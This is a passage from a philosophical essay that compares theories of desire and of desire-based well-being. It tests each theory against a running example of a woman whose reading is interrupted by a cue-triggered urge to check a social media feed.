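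If desires are beliefs of this kind, a recovering addict who is sure he has no reason to take a drug doesn't desire it, however much he craves it. Cue-triggered wanting would then not count as desire whenever it conflicts with a person's judgment. Ana's case is less clear, because she may think a few minutes on the feed would be mildly worthwhile.

Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good. A thing can appear good to someone who doesn't believe it is, much as two lines can look unequal to someone who has just measured them. This view fits cravings better, since the feed could look good to Ana for as long as the badge is lit, whatever she thinks of it. But for something to appear good to a person, it has to do more than pull them toward it, and the experiments on cues measured only that pull.

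Scanlon also described what he called desire in the directed-attention sense. A person has such a desire if the thought of something keeps coming to her in a favorable light, so that she keeps noticing considerations that seem to favor it. This fits the way a craving can keep drawing someone's attention after she has decided against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that desires direct attention in other ways that seem just as important. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice news and conversations about the game, not only reasons for wanting the team to win.

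Cue-triggered wanting doesn't always count as desire on Scanlon's account, which requires attention to apparent reasons, not just to the cue. Ana has a desire in this sense if she keeps thinking that a friend may have replied to her, but not if the badge merely keeps catching her eye. The cocaine users who pressed one button more often without realizing it presumably had no such desire.

### Reward learning and clusters of features

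According to Timothy Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the process that makes an action more likely after it has led to something the brain treats as a reward. He argues that the dopamine system responsible for this learning is the common cause of the action, the pleasure and some of the attention that we associate with desire. The usual objection is that a creature could then have desires even if it could never move or feel. On this theory, even if reward learning produced Ana's habit, she does not desire the unlocked phone unless her brain treats it as a reward.

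Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, objects that a reward arrives too late to explain why anyone pursued it. A man who loved a candy bar as a child buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it sickly. Schroeder's theory implies that he didn't want the candy bar itself, though he may have wanted a taste that he wrongly expected it to have. Pober thinks he plainly wanted the candy bar, and identifies desires with the rewards that the dopamine system predicts in response to cues. Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly hold that an addict's dopamine system adds motivation beyond what his desire for the drug provides, whereas on Pober's theory the addict just has a stronger desire. Pober's argument assumes that the dopamine system predicts rewards, which Berridge and Robinson deny.

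Other philosophers hold cluster theories, on which a state is a desire if it has enough of the usual features, such as a tendency to produce action, pleasure, favorable judgments and attention. The Weather Watchers and the recovering addict can then both have desires, though neither shows all of these features. The weakness of these theories is that "enough" is too vague to settle whether Ana's urge is a desire. The urge moves her and holds her attention, but it may not please her or make the feed seem worth opening.

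The table shows how each theory would classify the three processes. "Usually" allows for cases such as Bob's walk, where someone pursues an outcome that doesn't please him.

| A desire is | Cue-triggered wanting | Goal-directed desire | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disposition to bring something about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | If beliefs guide the action | Yes | No |
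| A disposition to feel pleasure in imagining something | If the prospect pleases | Usually | No |
| A belief that something is good or that there is reason to pursue it | If the person judges it worthwhile | Usually | No |
| An appearance of goodness | If the thing seems good | Usually | No |
| Attention to apparent reasons | If the person keeps noticing such reasons | Usually | No |
| Treating something as a reward (Schroeder) | If getting it registers as a reward | Usually | No |
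| Predicting a reward (Pober) | Yes | Usually | Perhaps, if habits store values |
| Enough of the usual features | Borderline | Yes | No |

Only the broadest definition clearly counts habits as desires. Goal-directed desire fits every theory well. The theories differ on cue-triggered wanting, and most of the entries depend on facts about the person that can't be inferred from the strength of an urge.

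The theories also measure the strength of a desire differently. The 9 and the 6 in Ana's example measure how strongly she is moved to act. Suppose the thought of the feed pleases her to degree 2 and the thought of the novel to degree 6. On the hedonic theory, her urge to open the feed still counts as a desire, but reading now scores 6 − 2 = +4 and opening the feed scores 2 − 6 = −4.

How we measure a desire's strength also matters on stressful days. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a parent may be readier to help a child when wide awake than when sleepy, without caring about the child any more. Cluster theories and Schroeder's theory can explain this, because both allow a desire to stay equally strong while its effect on action varies. Similarly, stress might increase the badge's pull on Ana without making her want the feed any more. Someone who defines strength as readiness to act would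 have to say that she does want it more.

### What writers on welfare assume

Many writers on welfare take the action theory for granted. According to Heathwood, economists and decision theorists generally do. D. M. Winch's textbook on welfare economics, for example, counts a person as better off if he is in a position he has chosen. Harriet Baber also ties preference to choice, except for choices people make out of a feeling of moral obligation.

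Richard Kraut's objection to the desire theory of well-being assumes the action theory of desire. He describes a man who voluntarily punishes himself. In the ordinary sense, the man doesn't want to be punished, but Kraut says that desire theorists can't use this as a reply, because their theory treats whatever we voluntarily seek as something we desire. If Kraut is right, the theory implies that the punishment is good for the man. But the objection works only against theorists who accept this broad definition of desire.

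Wayne Sumner, who is not himself a desire theorist, writes in passing that preference can plausibly be connected with welfare only if it is an attitude and not just a pattern of behavior. Heathwood agrees and argues for counting only desires that involve genuine attraction. Railton, whose remark about alienation did much to support desire theories, now doubts that a mere disposition to act can explain what is in a person's interests. He thinks a desire combines attraction to something with an effort to get it.

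Heathwood finds that most writers don't say which notion of desire they mean, so two people can both say that well-being is getting what one wants and still disagree about whether Ana should open the feed.

### Defining felt desire by salience

A theorist who finds the action theory too broad might count only desires that people feel, such as hunger, cravings and fear. One proposal is that these states are marked by motivational salience, the power of something to draw attention because it is relevant to a motive. Motivational salience includes incentive salience and the salience of threats. On this proposal, a desire is stronger the more it draws a person's attention or resists her efforts to turn her attention elsewhere.

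This theory would count cue-triggered wanting almost by definition, provided that the person feels it, so it would exclude the cocaine users' unnoticed preference. It would count Ana's urge at close to full strength, because the urge keeps interrupting her reading. Her desire to read might get less weight than it should, because someone absorbed in a novel isn't struggling to keep her mind on it.

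The proposal has some appeal as an account of what it is like to want something. It also offers a way to compare desires between people, which choices don't. It is less convincing as a measure of benefit, because it implies that making the badge harder to ignore would make the feed better for Ana. A theorist could avoid this result by giving weight to pleasure and considered judgments alongside felt desires, but would then have to say how much each counts.

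### Why the best theory of desire would not be enough

Smithies says the man in Quinn's example has no desire to turn on radios. Heathwood says he has one, but only in the behavioral sense. They agree that turning on radios does him no good, so their disagreement about what to call his state doesn't affect their conclusion about his well-being. A desire theorist can likewise accept the action theory of desire and still count only some desires toward well-being.

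A desire theorist can also base well-being on something that the best theory doesn't call a desire. Heathwood says that if Schroeder is right, being attracted to something might not be a desire at all. He would then call himself a "genuine attraction theorist" and keep the rest of his view. Heathwood also lists philosophers who start from other attitudes. Scanlon thinks achieving our aims is good for us, Valerie Tiberius appeals to what we value, and Fred Feldman appeals to taking pleasure in things.

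Theories of desire sometimes depend on claims about value. Smithies's argument about the radios relies on the premise that every intrinsic desire gives a person some reason to act, which Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit have disputed. Anyone who accepts the premise has already decided that a pointless urge can't be a desire, so they can't use the resulting theory as independent evidence that satisfying such an urge is worthless.

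Smithies concludes that desire is too narrow a basis for well-being. On his theory, an animal that can't imagine anything beyond its present situation has no desires, but it may still feel pleasure and pain, so its life can go well or badly. He therefore prefers theories of well-being that count pleasure as well as desire.

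## Counting only desires that involve genuine attraction

Heathwood counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, so even if Ana's urge is a desire, it counts on his view only if the feed appeals to her.

Heathwood starts from an example of Justin Gosling's. After a morning's work, a man longs to go for a walk. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, so he spends the afternoon visiting instead, with a sinking heart. He says afterwards that he didn't want to visit at all. But nobody forced him, and he chose the visit over the walk, so it also seems true that he wanted to visit more than to walk. If "want" meant the same thing in both statements, they would contradict each other. Heathwood concludes that the word is ambiguous. He borrows another example from Parfit, in which a friend says, without contradicting herself, that she doesn't want the two of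 you to do what she wants today, because she wants to do what you want.

| | Behavioral desire | Genuine-attraction desire |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A state that disposes a person to do what she thinks will bring something about | Finding something appealing, with at least some enthusiasm |
| Can she voluntarily do what she has no desire to do? | No | Yes |
| What makes it stronger | She would choose its object over more alternatives | Its object appeals to her more |

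David Lewis drew much the same distinction between cold and warm desires, as did David Hume between calm and violent passions. Hume's wording suggests that there may be only one kind of state, with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its violence. Heathwood accepts either description, provided that either magnitude can be zero. He objects to the name "appetitive desire" because it suggests only urges for things like water or a cigarette. He says that genuine attraction includes those urges, but that people can also be attracted to a job offer or to their candidate's winning an election.

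### Four problem cases

Heathwood argues for his restriction by showing that it solves four problems for desire theories. In one of his cases, you and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full so that your friend will take it. You crave the slice all evening but never wish you had chosen differently. You seem to have sacrificed your own interests. But you did what you most wanted in the behavioral sense, so a theory based on behavioral desire implies that you did what was best for you.

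Desire theorists can explain some sacrifices by their later effects. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five people loses all the satisfactions he would have had if he had lived. But if you give a friend your slice of pizza, you lose no later satisfactions. Heathwood says this is still a sacrifice because the slice appealed to you and your friend's having it did not, so you gave up something that would have been good for you.

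Heathwood admits that real cases are more complicated. Suppose the slice appeals to you to degree 7, and your friend having it appeals to you to degree 2. Eating it scores 7 − 2 = +5, and giving it away scores 2 − 7 = −5. Now suppose the thought of having taken it would also repel you to degree 6. Eating it then scores 7 − 2 − 6 = −1, and giving it away scores 2 − 7 + 6 = +1. He accepts that giving it away would then be better for you. This is why, unlike Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt, he doesn't exclude moral or altruistic desires altogether. On his view, people who care warmly about their ideals or about other people can benefit when those ideals or people do well.

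The second problem is compulsion, as in Parfit's drug case. Parfit doesn't say whether the daily injection appeals to the addict. Heathwood is inclined to think it doesn't, which would make the addict like Quinn's man, who turns on radios without enthusiasm. On Heathwood's theory, neither of them benefits from getting what they want. Parfit's solution was to count global desires, but that brings back the problem of self-sacrifice. The man who diverts the trolley may prefer, on the whole, a life that ends that way, and a theory of global desires would then imply that it was the best life for him.

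If the drug does appeal to the addict, and continues to while it takes effect, Heathwood accepts that it is good for him. The addict in the example never falls ill, needs a larger dose or worries about running out, so giving him the drug is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby. Heathwood also considers a drug that unexpectedly has no effect. A person who took it to feel relaxed gets nothing he was attracted to. But a recovering heroin addict may have come to find the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug appealing in itself, and then performing it does him a little good. The missing high and his dismay at having given in probably outweigh that good.

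The third case is a smoker who quits. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly but never smokes. At every moment he does what he most wants to do in the behavioral sense, so a theory based on behavioral desire implies that he had a good month. But he would say it was terrible. Quitting may have been worth it for his health, but suppose he dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month. Then quitting only made his last month worse. According to Heathwood, this is because smoking appealed to him and not smoking didn't, so his genuine-attraction desires were frustrated all month.

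In an example from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees and forms a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, which is certain to be satisfied, but she feels nothing, because she knows dinosaurs are extinct. She seems no better off than if she had spent the same day without overhearing the remark or thinking about it. Yet she would choose not being eaten over almost anything else she wanted that day, so if choices determine the strength of a desire, she has received an enormous benefit. Heathwood replies that Lois's desire isn't the kind that counts, because she has no feelings about the possibility.

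The four cases support the restriction to different degrees. Lois's case is the clearest, since Feldman says outright that Lois feels nothing. In the drug case, Heathwood has to guess what the addict feels. He also treats the smoker's craving as genuine attraction without considering whether it might resemble the addict's.

### The chess player who doesn't mind losing

One objection to excluding cool desires is that doing so may exclude too much. Heathwood imagines a being that has only behavioral desires and is playing chess to win. Winning seems good for this being. He thinks people say this because they are imagining someone like Spock, the supposedly emotionless character in *Star Trek*. But some things do appeal to Spock, who even cries in one episode. The being is more like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The being will try to win but won't mind if it loses, and Heathwood concludes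 that neither winning nor anything else would do it any good.

His theory doesn't require a conclusion that strong. Someone could agree with him that satisfying such a being's behavioral desires would not be good for it, and still hold that knowledge or achievement would be.

### Three objections and an alternative

In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) raises three objections to this restriction. One is that the same desire can start out enthusiastic, become merely motivating and then become enthusiastic again. If behavioral and genuine-attraction desires were different states, it would be surprising for a desire to switch between them while its object stayed the same. Mariqueo-Russell thinks there is more likely one state with two components. Heathwood can accept this, since he allows for a single state with two magnitudes. He need only say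 that the attraction, not the motivation, determines how much the person benefits.

The objection about anhedonia is harder to answer. People with anhedonia, which is common in depression, lose interest or pleasure in things. In mild cases they may still pursue what they want, but without much excitement. Mariqueo-Russell finds it hard to believe that getting what they want does nothing for their well-being. Suppose a woman has wanted for years to publish a novel, but is mildly depressed when it comes out and feels nothing. Its publication still seems good for her in one respect.

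A defender could reply that genuine attraction is a disposition, which can exist without showing itself. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, similarly interprets it as involving a positive emotion or similar state toward the thing desired, or a disposition to have one. The novelist may still have the disposition while depression prevents her from feeling anything. This reply becomes less convincing the longer the depression lasts, because it eventually becomes more natural to say that she has lost the disposition.

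Mariqueo-Russell's remaining objection is that some people sacrifice themselves enthusiastically. A parent who can save her children from terrible harm may be eager to do it, however badly she is harmed herself. If she dies, Heathwood can say that she sacrificed the satisfactions she would have had later. If she survives and never regrets it, he may have to say that it wasn't a sacrifice, as he does of the person who would feel awful about taking the pizza. That seems less plausible when a parent loses her sight saving her children than it does for small favors, where it seems right.

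Mariqueo-Russell thinks a desire theorist can count all desires, as long as she doesn't assume that they motivate people in proportion to their strength. Someone might spend a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution because he wants to help the campaign, even though he wants to be in the park more. The weaker desire motivates him more than its strength warrants, so he frustrates a stronger one and makes himself worse off. Depression can make a strong desire motivate someone too little. One man wanted so much to attend his son's wedding that he underwent electroshock therapy beforehand, but when the day came he couldn't get out of bed, which he said broke his heart. His desire was apparently as strong as ever but no longer moved him, and on this view the depression harmed him by frustrating it.

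This is a promising way to think about cues. Mariqueo-Russell says a driver's sudden urge to shout at another motorist is a minor desire with unusual motivating force, because it disappears as soon as the driver's attention shifts. Ana's urge also disappears when she puts the phone in a drawer. Its motivating force might be 9 and its strength as a desire only 2, in which case reading is better for her by eight points.

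But the theory doesn't explain where the 2 comes from. Mariqueo-Russell says that his view is compatible with several theories of desire, but the number for Ana's urge would differ between them. How quickly an urge fades is only a rough guide, because someone can also forget a real desire for dinner when the phone rings. A theorist needs some measure of how much the feed matters to Ana other than the force of her urge, and an obvious candidate is how much the feed appeals to her.

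### Attraction and explanation

John Rawls imagined a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass, and critics of desire theories often use him to argue that satisfying some desires is worthless. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, replies that satisfying a desire benefits a person if, and only if, she could explain what attracts her to its object in a way other people would understand, even if they don't share her taste. On this view, if the man finds counting grass as soothing as a walk on the beach, then counting it is good for him. A woman who watches the sunset every evening, and can say only that she was brought up to do so, doesn't benefit from watching it. Bruckner compares her sunset-watching to a habit of always tying the left shoe first.

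Eden Lin argues in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* (2016) that Bruckner's account gives plausible results for the wrong reason. On Lin's view, counting grass is good for the man because something about it attracts him, whether or not he can describe what that is. A reply to Lin, *Belief Desire and Giving and Asking for Reasons*, defends Bruckner's account by appealing to what it is to have a desire. It accepts that the two accounts count the same desires and argues that this is not a coincidence.

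The psychology of cues and habits gives some reason to doubt that people's explanations of their desires show what attracts them. Someone who says she eats popcorn at the cinema because it tastes good may be responding to the setting, so people can apparently give an intelligible reason for wanting something that doesn't attract them. Ana could say that she likes to know what her friends are doing, but that might have nothing to do with why she reached for the phone. Infants can't explain anything, yet they are plainly attracted to some things. So it seems better to ask what attracts a person than what she can explain.

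### Pleasure and displeasure in place of desire

Heathwood describes genuine attraction with words such as "appeal", "enthusiasm" and "gusto". In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) thinks a theory of well-being needs something more definite. On his view, our attitude toward something makes it good for us if and only if we are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for us if and only if we are disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it, so a person can take pleasure in things she only imagines. Pallies builds on Smithies's hedonic analysis of desire but remains neutral about what desire is.

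He separates pleasure from displeasure because he thinks a single attitude can't explain both benefit and harm. In one example, three violinists play at a party. Newbie would be thrilled if people listened, but doesn't expect them to and wouldn't be upset if they didn't. Diva assumes everyone will listen and hates the thought of being ignored. Paycheck only wants her fee. All three are so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone listened.

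| | If people listen | If nobody listens |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | Very good for her | Makes little or no difference |
| Diva | Makes little or no difference | Very bad for her |
| Paycheck | Makes little or no difference | Makes little or no difference |

Newbie and Diva both want people to listen, so the strength of their desires alone can't explain the difference between them. Nor can we explain it by giving all frustrations more weight than satisfactions, or the reverse, because the imbalance runs in opposite directions for the two women. In an earlier paper, *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies gives a similar example about ants. He would hate to have ants all over him, but he isn't delighted each day to find that he doesn't. If he is right, the Frustration View is false, because failing to get what attracts us isn't bad in itself, although we may also be averse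 to going without it. *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* argues that doing things because they attract us contributes to a good life in a way that doing things out of aversion does not.

Unlike hedonism, this view holds that well-being depends on more than how a person feels. Newbie feels the same whether or not anyone listens, but Pallies thinks it is better for her if they do. Similarly, someone in Nozick's experience machine who believes she has written a novel takes pleasure in it, but she misses the further good of actually having written one. A desire theorist can therefore accept much of this view and keep the intuition that first made her doubt hedonism.

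In a discussion of the neuroscience of wanting, Pallies imagines an addict who wears a device that releases a drug into his blood when he presses a button. The addict has an endless supply and gets no pleasure from the drug or from the thought of it. He just has a regular urge to take it, which goes away when he presses the button. Pallies finds it implausible that this makes him better off than someone with no urges and no drug. Going without might be unpleasant, which would explain why a real addict is often better off with a dose, at least in the short term. But relief from that unpleasantness doesn't show that satisfying the urge is good in itself.

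### Which side of the line Ana's urge falls on

Heathwood doesn't discuss cue-triggered wanting, so applying his distinction to it goes beyond what he has argued. It's unclear whether such wanting involves genuine attraction. Berridge and Robinson say that cues become attractive, and the rats in their experiments sniffed and nibbled at them, which suggests that it does. But Heathwood warns that words like "attracted" also have a thin sense, in which electrons are attracted to protons and Quinn's man is attracted to radios. Moving toward something, even eagerly, may be attraction only in this sense.

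His description of genuine attraction can be read in at least three ways, which give different results for Ana's urge and for calm plans that no cue has set off. Suppose Ana has been putting her grandmother's letters in order, a few every Sunday. She wants them in order for its own sake, and she would stop if she found out they were copies. She doesn't look forward to the work or feel any tug toward it, but she rarely misses a Sunday.

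| Genuine attraction is | Ana's urge to open the feed | Ana's plan to sort the letters |
|---|---|---|
| A felt pull toward something | Counts, at nearly full strength | Hardly counts |
| Finding something appealing | Counts if the feed itself seems inviting | Counts if she is keen to have the letters in order, however quietly |
| Expecting pleasure from something | Counts if she thinks she will enjoy the feed | Counts if she thinks she will enjoy the work or the result |

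Some of what Heathwood writes suggests that a felt pull is enough for genuine attraction. He says the smoker wants a cigarette badly, and he includes urges for cigarettes among genuine attractions. But if a felt pull were enough, the restriction would exclude very few of the desires that cues produce. Opening the feed would again be better for Ana than reading, and Parfit's addict would benefit every morning if he felt his craving.

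Reading attraction as expected pleasure gives a much clearer result. An increase in κ can strengthen an urge without changing how much a person expects to enjoy its object, so stress would not make the feed any better for Ana. But a person can believe that they would enjoy something without feeling any enthusiasm for it. A depressed man may be sure that he would enjoy a party and still not find the idea attractive. A football fan may be excited about her team winning rather than about the pleasure she will get from it. Heathwood says that people view what attracts them with pleasure, which suggests that the thought of it pleases them now.

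That leaves appeal, which seems closest to what he means. By this standard, some cue-triggered wanting counts as genuine attraction and some doesn't. The prospect of salt may well have pleased the rats that lacked sodium, but it is much harder to believe that the shock rod pleased the rats that kept returning to it. Ana's urge could be like either, and we can't tell which from its strength.

Heathwood suggests a test for genuine attraction that could help. If a person is genuinely attracted to something and believes she has it, she takes pleasure in it. Suppose Ana opens the feed and still feels drawn to it as she scrolls, but takes no pleasure in it. Then her urge was not genuine attraction. If the urge instead vanishes as soon as the feed loads, it fails Heathwood's other requirement, that she must still want the thing while she is getting it. In both cases the feed does her no good. It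 is good for her only if she enjoys it, and few people would deny that she gets something out of it in that case.

This is difficult to use as a test. Heathwood thinks we should explain pleasure in terms of attraction, so someone who insisted that Ana's urge was genuine attraction could infer that she must be enjoying herself. To resist this inference, we need evidence of pleasure that doesn't depend on what she pursues. People's ratings and rats' facial expressions provide some, but neither is a perfect measure. If the rats' urge were genuine attraction, Heathwood would have to say that they took pleasure in their shocks, which is a good reason for him to keep classifying wanting without liking as behavioral desire.

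This would create a problem for Heathwood's account of the smoker. Suppose the smoker no longer enjoys cigarettes, and his cravings are only cue-triggered wanting. Then he wasn't genuinely attracted to smoking, so not smoking frustrated no desire that counts. But his month was still terrible. The obvious explanation is that craving is unpleasant and he was averse to it. Heathwood can accept this explanation, because wanting a craving to stop is a desire that involves real feeling. Some urges would then matter to well-being because of how they feel, even if satisfying them does no good.

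The same idea gives a more plausible account of Ana's evening. Suppose she takes pleasure in reading to degree 6 and wouldn't mind missing it. She takes no pleasure in the feed, but ignoring a lit badge irritates her to degree 2. If the amounts of pleasure and displeasure determine how good or bad things are for her, reading while ignoring the badge comes to 6 − 2 = +4, and opening the feed comes to 0. If ignoring the badge irritated her to degree 7 instead, reading would come to −1, and opening the feed would be better for her.

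But no badge, however annoying, could make her evening better than the +6 she would have had without one. On the simple theory, though, an urge of strength 13 would make opening the feed worth 13 − 6 = +7, so a company that lit up her phone would have made her better off.

This improved view has more trouble explaining the value of the letters. If what matters is being pleased by a thing, or being disposed to be, then Ana's Sundays may do her no good. They probably do her some good, because most people who work steadily at something would be pleased to see it finished, and that disposition is enough. But Pallies describes a woman, Eva, who walks to work through the park because her parents taught her that this was better than walking through the city. She values the walks and believes they are good for her, but she has never taken any pleasure in them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing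 if these beliefs gradually faded.

Eva absorbed her opinion of the park as a child and has never thought about it, but Ana might have considered carefully what to do with the letters and decided that she wanted her family to be able to read them. If she would feel nothing even after finishing, a theorist who still thinks that finishing is good for her has to appeal to something other than attraction, such as the fact that she endorses the plan on reflection.

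## Counting only informed or endorsed desires

Ana may never feel anything about her grandmother's letters, even once she has sorted them. But she has thought about why she wants to sort them, and she might still want to if she knew everything about the letters, her family and herself. Many philosophers think this is what makes a desire count. On their theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were better informed, whether or not it excites her.

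### Four theories of informed desire

Hobbes wrote that a man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, replied that people often want what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to make them ill. They foresee the illness but don't feel it in advance, so the thought of it doesn't weaken the desire enough. What they want may also disappoint them once they have it, and Sidgwick compared such things to Dead Sea apples, a legendary fruit that turned to ash in the mouth.

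Sidgwick suggested that the desirable is what a person would desire if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. A person's good on the whole is then what he would now seek if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined every consequence of every course open to him. Sidgwick says "now" because some choices change people's desires for the worse. A man who has sunk into the life of a contented pig may have no regrets, but he might have chosen differently if he could have imagined that life beforehand.

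Richard Brandt turned this idea into a psychological test in 1979. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though no therapist offers it as a treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly thinks about the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may persuade, reward or relax her, because Brandt wants only facts and logic to affect the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational otherwise. Brandt proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

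James Griffin, in his 1986 book *Well-Being*, counted informed desires, which people form by appreciating the nature of what they desire. He noticed a problem with this: he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't learned to like it.

Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking the informed person for advice. Railton imagines giving a man, A, full knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and flawless reasoning about means to ends, and calls the result A+. As quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he then asks A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The distinction matters whenever becoming informed would change what is good for the person. For example,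 A+ has no use for a map because he already knows the way, but he would want A to want one. Similarly, A+ may love caviar but want A to have toast.

### Ana's desire and her urge

None of these philosophers discussed cue-triggered wanting in the neuroscientists' sense, so we have to infer what their theories imply about it. Ana's desire to read is the easier case because it depends on what she believes about the novel. Full information would strengthen the desire if the novel is better than she thinks and weaken it if the novel is worse.

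Her urge may not respond to information in this way. Sidgwick assumed that champagne tempts people because they can't feel tomorrow's headache today. But if cue-triggered wanting can increase when expected pleasure does not, a person could forecast the outcome perfectly and still feel the same pull. Sidgwick also remarks that people sometimes give in to a desire while aware that the good they seem to expect from it is an illusion.

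This is a bigger problem for Brandt, because a desire passes his test if it persists when the person knows the facts. An urge that doesn't depend on beliefs could persist whatever the person learns, and so count as rational. Information could even shift the sum in the urge's favor. Suppose Ana learns that the novel is half as good as she thought and that there is nothing new on the feed. Her desire to read falls from 6 to 3, but her urge stays at 9. The sum for opening the feed rises from 9 − 6 = +3 to 9 − 3 = +6, although she has learned nothing good about the feed.

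Brandt accepted a similar result. He wrote that people may learn some desires so firmly at an early age that every attempt to extinguish them fails, and that his definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett points out that it also counts the desires of a compulsive eater who knows all the risks as rational, along with those of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job.

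Sennett suggests a third category. Desires that the facts would create or strengthen would be rational, those they would alter would be irrational, and those they would leave unchanged would be neither. This would stop Brandt's theory from counting Ana's urge as rational. But the facts might also leave a simple liking for novels unchanged, and then reading would no longer count either.

### Extinction and relapse

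Whether urges would survive Brandt's test is partly a factual question. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes the methods Brandt relied on for unlearning a desire. We can pair the thing we want with something unpleasant, or stop pairing it with anything pleasant. The method that matters most to Brandt's argument is discrimination, in which we remind ourselves how the thing differs from similar things.

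Hubin imagines a woman who has associated turning on taps with cool drinks for so long that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. On Brandt's theory, she should keep reminding herself of the difference between a running tap and a drink, and her desire is irrational if it fades and rational if it doesn't, even though turning on taps is equally pointless in both cases.

Research on conditioning gives some reason to think that such desires often wouldn't fade. According to Dill and Holton, a rat's desire for an addictive drug can last for much of its life. Even a response that has disappeared may come back. Pavlov extinguished dogs' salivation by repeatedly presenting a cue without food, and found that some of it returned after a rest. Later experimenters found that an extinguished response often returns when the animal leaves the place where it stopped responding.

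Drug cues can make addicts relapse long after withdrawal, so it is unclear what it would mean for a desire to survive vivid reflection on the facts. A drinker's craving might disappear after weeks of such reflection in a clinic, then return outside his old bar. The craving would seem irrational if we checked in the clinic but rational if we checked at the bar. Vivid reflection could also set off the craving, since Dill and Holton say that merely thinking of a drug can do so.

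Talking therapies help some addicts, but they usually teach people to avoid cues and cope with cravings, so their success doesn't show that knowing the facts removes a craving. However, nobody can carry out Brandt's procedure in its ideal form, and perhaps picturing the facts with perfect vividness would remove urges that ordinary reflection does not.

Brandt had a reason not to make his test stricter. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, quotes his worry that almost any learned desire, even a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, could conceivably weaken if a person kept dwelling on how it was learned. He therefore called a desire irrational only if reflection actually would diminish it. Piper objects that "would" is still hypothetical, so Brandt hasn't distinguished what would actually happen from what we can conceive of happening. This objection seems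 too quick, since we can conceive of a vase surviving a fall that would in fact break it. But Brandt's answer does mean that affection for one's mother and the alcoholic's craving both pass the test because they are hard to get rid of.

### An adviser who manages the urge

Griffin's theory may exclude Ana's urge even if it would persist once she knew the facts, because the urge came from repeated pairing of the feed with a badge rather than from appreciating the feed. But it is hard to separate urges acquired by pairing from desires based on appreciation. A man who feels an urge for a peach when he smells one may have acquired the urge by eating peaches, which is also how he learned what they are like.

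Railton's theory deals with urges better because it asks what Ana's fully informed self would want Ana to want. If urges survive information, this adviser may also have the urge to open a feed, but having that urge is different from wanting Ana to want to open it. The adviser can treat Ana's urge as a fact about Ana's psychology. She might ignore it, or want Ana to put the phone in a drawer. If ignoring the badge would spoil the evening's reading, she might want Ana to look at the feed for a minute and then return to the novel. The urge would then affect what was good for Ana, although satisfying it would not be good in itself.

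The adviser can treat Ana's habit as a fact to manage too. She might want Ana to keep unlocking her phone if that is how Ana's sister reaches her, and to stop otherwise. The other theories leave the habit out because it isn't a desire. If we called it one, it might be less likely than the urge to pass Brandt's test, since people can often override a habit once they notice it.

| Theory | Desire to read | Urge to open the feed | Habit of unlocking the phone |
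|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Counts, as corrected by a perfect forecast | Counts if it would outlast the forecast | Not a desire |
| Brandt | Counts if it would survive the facts | Probably counts | Not a desire |
| Griffin | Counts if it comes from appreciating the novel | Doubtful | Not a desire |
| Railton | Counts if the adviser would want Ana to have it | A fact to manage | A fact to manage |

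### Doubts about the fully informed self

Heathwood points out that the adviser, A+, might find A's ignorance and bad taste pathetic and wish him ill. We could stipulate that A+ wants only what is good for A, but then the theory is circular, because it defines a person's good as whatever someone who wanted that person's good would want for him.

It may also be impossible for anyone to be fully informed. In 1994 David Sobel gave the example of a woman comparing all the first kisses she could have had. She would need to know what each would have been like, but after a few she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. She could forget each kiss before the next, but she would have to remember them all to compare them. Connie Rosati similarly argued that what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it, and that one person can't have all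 the characters needed to appreciate every life open to her.

David Velleman argues against Brandt that there is no single ideally vivid way to present the facts. A smoker could learn the risks from a table of death rates or from an afternoon on a cancer ward. Both might be accurate yet leave him with different desires.

The problems that Sobel and Rosati raise are most serious for choices between whole lives. They are less serious for Ana's choice, since she already knows what it is like to read a novel and to scroll through a feed. Some idealizing theories require much less than full information. David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams, in his theory of reasons for action, required only the absence of false beliefs. But Velleman's objection applies to small choices too. Ana could see a preview of tonight's posts and a count of the evenings she has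 lost to her phone. Both could be true and vivid, and what she wanted might depend on which she saw last.

### Whether desires need improving

In 2005 David Enoch asked why someone who thinks that desires make things good for us should want to improve those desires first. It makes sense to put new batteries in a watch because the watch may show the wrong time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and new batteries would be pointless. Enoch concluded that philosophers who idealize desires are adjusting them to fit answers they already believe for other reasons.

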